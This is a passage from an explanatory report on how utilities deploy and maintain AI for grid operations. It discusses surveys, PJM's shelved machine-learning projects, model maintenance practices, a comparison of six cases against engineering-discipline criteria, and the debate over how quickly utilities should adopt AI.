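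New York regulators and the two petitioners in Connecticut argue that they cannot assess such risks without knowing where the systems are. Dennis DiBari of New York's Department of Public Service called the possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure "a new risk category". Their argument strongly supports an inventory of AI systems, which costs far less than approving every system. It gives less support to new rules on solar forecasts and document searches, where existing duties and ordinary checks may be enough.

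EEPower claims that most utilities run more AI than their leaders realise, because suppliers build it into other products. It offers no figures, but if the claim is true, the first AI inventories will be incomplete. A regulator would also learn very little from an entry such as "AI used for voltage management". A useful entry would state whether a person approves each action, how many megawatts the system can affect, who supplies the model and its data, when it was last tested and what takes over if it fails.

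With those details, a regulator could find where companies rely on the same software, which no single company can see. Suppose one supplier's software controls 300 MW for each of five utilities. Each utility might plan for the loss of its own 300 MW and comply with every standard, but one faulty update could remove all 1,500 MW at once.

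## How mature engineering practice is

No regulator yet has a full list of the AI systems that utilities run, and New York's first inventory is not due until November. Outsiders learn about everyday practice from surveys, a few companies' accounts of their own projects, and reviews of published research. The surveys mostly cover how many utilities use AI, with much less on how they test and maintain it.

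### What the surveys measure

The survey most relevant to grid control rooms comes from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* reports responses from 109 participants from 26 countries, including 58 system operators, collected between late 2022 and early 2023. A working group asked them where they used or were considering machine learning, and what helped or held them back.

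The group then chose five uses for closer study, partly because they were fairly mature: forecasting renewable output, checking whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, handling alarms and reports, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congestion. CIGRE's public summary gives no adoption rates, and the answers predate the control-room trials of language models.

Newer surveys come mainly from companies with something to sell. National Grid Partners, the venture capital arm of the utility National Grid, has surveyed utility leaders every year since 2024. Utility Dive reported the 2025 results, and the *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026) gives the latest. T&D World's *Deloitte* covers a survey by the consultancy Deloitte.

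| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | Main result for engineering practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation, 2025 | National Grid Partners, which invests in AI start-ups | 166 utility leaders | 61% worried that a lack of AI talent would hold back their plans |
| Innovation, 2026 | National Grid Partners | 134 innovation leaders at US utilities | 84% took more than a year to get projects from pilot to full rollout |
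| Grid resilience, April 2026 | Deloitte, which sells consulting | Executives from 60 investor-owned US utilities | Inspections, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management were the most mature uses of AI |

The 84% figure is up from 78% in 2025 and 66% in 2024. Even if the respondents were a random sample, 134 answers leave a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the latest rise could be chance. The rise since 2024 is less likely to be chance. The question was about innovation projects in general, so the answers do not show how long AI projects take.

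Journalists and commentators also describe the same numbers differently, making utilities' progress on AI sound faster or slower. According to Utility Dive, 42% of utilities in the 2025 survey planned targeted AI deployments within two years. Power Magazine's *Empowering the Grid*, which seems to describe the same survey, reports that 42% were still in the exploratory or early stages.

L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance. Verdantix's *Market Insight* reports that adoption remains limited in real-time autonomous control. This fits the cases in Britain, the Netherlands and California, where the software informs or advises staff. Drawing on a survey of utilities and oil and gas companies, S&P Global (2026) reports that adoption has been wide but not always well managed, and that short-term returns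 have been inconsistent.

None of these results shows how many utilities test a model independently, keep its old versions or rehearse working without it.

### What PJM tried and dropped

*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes the attempts to use AI at PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. It lists five things a company needs before it deploys AI: skilled staff, a clear purpose, good data, people to look after the models, and security and risk management.

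PJM opened an online training academy in 2023, and more than 333 employees have spent nearly 4,000 hours on it, an average of about 12 hours each. Employees can learn what a model can do in that time, but not nearly enough to maintain one.

The grid operator PJM calls maintaining its forecasting models "care and feeding". In spring 2020, pandemic restrictions cut its weekday peak demand by an average of 10.4%. A model trained on earlier years that predicted a peak of 100,000 MW would have been about 10,400 MW too high, an error everyone would have noticed. Gradual changes are harder to handle because there is no obvious day to retrain the model or switch to a backup. Alarms and dashboards help only if somebody has time to act on them.

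PJM abandoned or shelved at least four projects.

| Project | What worked | Why PJM stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting power exchanged with neighbouring grids | A learned model did exceptionally well at some of the borders | PJM had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it |
| Finding unusual bids in a market for hedging congestion costs | The software found outliers | Changes in market data broke the displays, and an unusual bid did not prove bad intent |
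| Finding unusual demand at individual points on the grid | Anomalies appeared on screen as a storm crossed the area | The anomalies did not tell anyone what to do |
| Spotting outage requests that involve new equipment | One algorithm balanced false alarms and misses better than the others | Requests from different companies needed different preparation, which made the process too complex |

PJM stopped none of these projects because of poor accuracy in the original tests. The first was run by a team of volunteers with other jobs, so the work dragged on for years and members who left were hard to replace. PJM concluded that volunteers can take machine learning only so far, and that teams should decide at the start what people will do with the results.

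The third lesson is that AI does not replace human judgement. PJM's example is a violent storm in 2022, when 16 transmission outages left the grid at risk of cascading failures. PJM's tools mainly handle one overloaded line and one possible failure at a time. Its researchers later developed a method that calculates how much demand to disconnect to relieve several overloads together. The method uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to switch off. The tests went well, but PJM staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it out.

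PJM's last lesson is to consider starting small. Its example is a chatbot that searches PJM's public manuals and market rules. Testers found the chatbot useful but imperfect.

All of this comes from one company in 2024, but it is better evidence about engineering practice than most of the surveys because it shows what happened to particular models after they passed their first tests.

### From research to the control room

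Marot (2024), in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, concludes that system operators need to change how they do research and development to build AI tools faster while keeping testing and safety standards high. Marot works for the French operator RTE and led the CIGRE working group. His roadmap uses a survey of 110 experts that is probably CIGRE's own, so the roadmap and the CIGRE survey do not count as independent evidence.

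Engineers often describe this kind of progress with technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (proven in operation). For a new forecast, the path looks roughly like this, and a project can stall at any step:

1. Choose a decision that the forecast will change. PJM's demand anomalies failed here.

2. Test the model on past data. Researchers usually work with a cleaned archive, while the control room has live readings that arrive late or not at all. A model can look excellent in the archive and stumble on the first missing value.

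3. Connect it to the operator's existing software, within the security rules. Zhang of the software company Utilidata told Utility Dive that utilities cannot use suggestions from AI because they lack the technology and communications to act on them. Utilidata sells such technology, so it has an interest in saying this.

4. Run it in shadow, then let staff use it for a limited purpose. TenneT reached this step with GridOptions by replacing fresh daily plans with a short, familiar list.

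5. Hand it to a team with the time and budget to maintain it. PJM's forecast of exchanges with its neighbours stopped just before this point, even though a plan to put it into use already existed.

A model can also return to an earlier step. For example, a forecast in daily use may have to go back to the second step if the operator replaces its energy management system or changes how it records small solar plants.

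The third step is easier if researchers can work on a realistic copy of the control room's systems that receives live data but cannot send commands out. Otherwise the first realistic test happens in the control room. Power Magazine's article also recommends trying new tools on a digital twin with no physical connection to the grid.

Some of the delay comes from how utilities organise the work. The Power Magazine opinion article *Why AI Pilots Stall Without Operating Discipline* blames teams that answer to the IT department instead of to the people responsible for reliability, and managers who count pilots launched instead of outages avoided. Roberts (2026), in *Why can't utilities innovate?*, writes that every utility wants to be third in line for a new technology. Waiting is sensible for each utility but leaves nobody to go first. Quinn Nakayama of the Californian utility PG&E proposes paying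 someone to go first.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) gives a much bleaker figure, with only 5% of AI pilot projects delivering lasting value. That figure covers many sectors, so it is a poor guide to utilities. The laboratory attributes most failures to a mismatch between what a business needs and what it can do, which is close to PJM's experience.

### Keeping a model working

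**Data quality.** The Electric Power Research Institute's *Why Data Readiness is One of Utilities’ Most Urgent AI Challenges* (EPRI Journal, 2026) advises companies to fix their data before committing heavily to AI, as does PJM. Fixing data can also cause errors in a model already in use. Suppose a meter has always read 2% too high. A model trained on its readings learns to allow for the error, and its forecasts are fine. When a technician corrects the meter, the model keeps making the old allowance, so on a flow of 1,000 MW its estimate is suddenly off by about 20 MW. The people who maintain the meters therefore need to know which models use the readings.

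**Versioning.** To reproduce an old result, engineers need the code, the training data, the fitted parameters and a description of the computer that ran the model, since one bug in the British solar forecast gave different results on different machines. To investigate an incident, they also need the inputs, the output and a record of what staff did with it. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. This is one person's opinion, but a utility can easily test it by asking staff to reproduce a forecast from six months ago.

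Storage is hardly an obstacle to keeping records of a model's results. A forecast that runs every half-hour produces 17,520 results a year. At one megabyte each, the records would take up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Records for a language model need to be somewhat fuller, including the passages it retrieved and the exact model version.

Retraining a model and testing each new version takes staff time. If a utility has 20 models and each needs one day of staff time a fortnight, the total is 520 working days a year, or more than two full-time jobs. This work is easy to leave out of a pilot's budget because a pilot usually ends before the model needs retraining.

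**Dependence on suppliers.** Outside organisations developed the British solar forecast, the British reserve model and California's Genie. In the 2026 National Grid Partners survey, 34% of respondents said their companies work with start-ups, up from 28% a year earlier. If a start-up closes or changes its product, a utility that only rents access to a model may have no code, no training data and no right to retrain it. To reduce this risk, a contract can require the supplier to leave copies of the code and training data with a third party. Security requirements also limit the choice of supplier. PJM cannot readily use companies that fail to show they can protect confidential grid data.

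**Staff skills.** PJM wants people who understand both the grid and data science, and who can notice when data start to depart from past patterns. Such people are scarce, and a utility with only one such person has a weakness that software tests won't reveal. Participants in a project by Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative said wider use depends on workforce readiness, trusted data, validation, security and regulators' confidence.

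### What factories have published

Factories have to decide which machine does which job and when, a problem similar to choosing which power stations to run. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on using machine learning for this, in a version that covers work up to August 2026. It classifies 101 studies in detail but found documented routine use of only four learned systems. One plans assembly work at the computer maker Lenovo, two schedule different kinds of chip production, and one schedules the cracking of naphtha, an oil product, in a chemical plant. Another five systems had reached an experiment or a testbed.

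These counts show that an outsider can learn little from the literature about how learned scheduling systems perform over the years. They do not mean that 4% of these systems reach routine use, because Liu and colleagues chose many of the studies for what they could teach, and companies often use software without publishing anything about it.

There is least evidence about what happens when something goes wrong. Lenovo uses its system at four plants with 43 production lines, and planners can review and change each schedule. Lenovo's account gives no figures for how often planners have to do this, or whether they finish in time. Across the studies, Liu and colleagues found that fallbacks were mentioned more often than they were shown to work in time to meet a deadline. They found even less about how companies detect that a model is operating outside the conditions it was tested for, or how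 they retest it after a change.

A conventional optimisation program can prove that its plan is the best one available. When a learned model works alongside it, the proof still holds if the model only suggests a starting point that the program may overwrite. It may not hold if the model first rules out some power stations to save time, because the cheapest safe plan may need one of them. If that plan would have cost £1 million and the best remaining plan costs £1.05 million, the program will correctly report that the second plan is the best of the remaining options, and the operator will pay £50,000 too much without seeing an error.

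### Six cases against seven marks

The table compares the main cases against the seven marks of engineering discipline from the first section. "Not published" means the accounts discussed in earlier sections do not cover the point, though the operator may still do the work internally.

| | Britain: solar forecast and reserve model | Netherlands: GridOptions | France: agents in RTE's simulator | China: Grid Mind | California: Genie | Google: data-centre cooling |
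|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Targets for forecast error and reserve risk | Limits on switching | Competition rules | Voltage limits and a reward formula | Not published | Safety limits defined by site operators |
| Independent testing | Parallel run planned for the reserve model; results not published | Not published | Yes, in simulation | First version only, on a small test network | Staff tested it; error rates not published | Not published |
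| Change control | Not published | Operators discuss changes to the list of plans | Not in live use | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Monitoring | Solar service availability; live reserve shortfalls not published | Not published | Not in live use | Six weeks of trial results | Not published | Continuous and automatic |
| Rehearsed fallback | Staff can change the reserve; rehearsals not published | Standard arrangement; rehearsals not published | Not in live use | Not published | Other reviews continue; rehearsals not published | Automatic return to ordinary rules; rehearsals not published |
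| Incident reporting | Software faults in the solar project's report | Not published | Failed simulations | Failed test cases | Not published | Not published |
| Trained staff | Not published | Usability test with eight operators | Not in live use | Not published | Supplier met over 200 staff; training not published | Not published |

GridOptions does not use machine learning, so its entries describe how a company manages computed advice. RTE's closed-loop controllers are not included because they use conventional methods.

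Google describes the fullest protections, which is appropriate because its system also had the most authority. But the only evidence that those protections worked comes from Google. The most worrying gap is that Grid Mind's developers have not published how its twice-weekly updates were approved.

No one has published a rehearsal of the fallback for any of the five systems used or tried on live data. Operators may well rehearse anyway, since they already train for emergencies on simulators, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

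The difficulty arises partly because the industry has no agreed way to present such evidence. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, EPRI is developing one with more than 25 founding members, including NERC, PJM and Con Edison. Plans for the initiative, SAFERai.power, include a framework of risks and levels of autonomy, templates for suppliers and utilities to document what could go wrong, and an open-source toolkit for assessing each use. Outsiders could fill in many of the gaps in the table if utilities publish the completed templates; otherwise, the templates will mainly help the utilities themselves.

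### The dispute about pace

In his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, described an ultrasound of his unborn child that showed white spots near the heart. A geneticist told the family that the spots raised the risk of Down syndrome to 1 in 20. Jordan found that the statistics came from an older British study that used a lower-resolution machine. He concluded that the spots were probably noise that the newer machine could pick up, and the child was born healthy.

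The hospital's equipment had changed but the statistical rule had not, an example of distribution shift. Jordan argued more broadly that people were building large systems that make decisions from data before they had an engineering discipline for doing so, much as people built bridges, some of which collapsed, before civil engineering existed.

In electricity, the best support for Jordan's view is that shared tools, such as EPRI's assessment framework and the international requirements for AI in safety functions, are still being developed. PJM's broken market displays are a small example of what he feared, since the data changed and nobody was responsible for updating the displays.

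But Jordan was writing about society in general, and electricity grids are better prepared than most systems for a new kind of software. Grid engineers had the N-1 rule, relay testing and operator training long before they had neural networks. These methods limit the damage from a bad forecast whether or not anyone understands the model that made it. They help much less with a learned controller that acts on its own.

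One reply to Jordan is that utilities adopt slowly anyway. The 84% figure and Verdantix's finding on autonomous control are consistent with this. Research is moving faster than practice. NEETRAC (2026), a research centre at Georgia Tech, calculates that publications on AI in power systems grew 8.4-fold between 2011 and 2025, compared with 2.6-fold for power research overall.

Slow adoption is weak evidence of good engineering, however. Respondents to the National Grid Partners surveys blamed a cautious culture but also a shortage of people with AI skills. A company learns something from a year's delay if it spends the year testing a model, but not if it is waiting because it cannot hire anyone. PJM's decision to drop a good forecast that it could not maintain is stronger evidence, because PJM applied a standard even though that meant giving up a useful forecast.

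Utilities also reply that people stay in charge. NERC said in its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations that the operator should have the final say, and CAISO and PJM follow the same principle. This establishes who is responsible, but not whether operators would notice bad advice. The study of GridOptions, the most relevant test so far, did not include any bad advice.

The third reply is that caution can also do harm. Colman (2026), in *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*, reports that advocates of new tools, including tools for preventing wildfires, complain that years of rejection by regulators have discouraged utilities from pursuing them. The advocates may be right, but regulators also have to protect customers from paying for tools that do not work. Comparing outages or fires at similar utilities with and without a tool would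 be a better way to measure the harm from delay. The closest evidence to this is the British solar forecast, which greatly reduced large errors, though even its financial savings are estimates.

Whether another year of testing is worth the delay depends on the system. Suppose a utility is making that decision about a solar forecast, and a blackout would cost £1 billion, an invented figure. NESO puts the benefit of its own solar forecast at up to £30 million a year. If the delay meant losing £30 million, it would be worthwhile only if the extra testing lowered the chance of a blackout by at least three percentage points, which is hard to believe for a forecast backed up by reserve.

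The voltage controller in the earlier example of a 2,000 MW city would save about 6,400 megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly £500,000 at £80 per megawatt-hour. Delaying it by a year for testing would pay for itself if the testing lowered the chance of a blackout by 0.05 percentage points.
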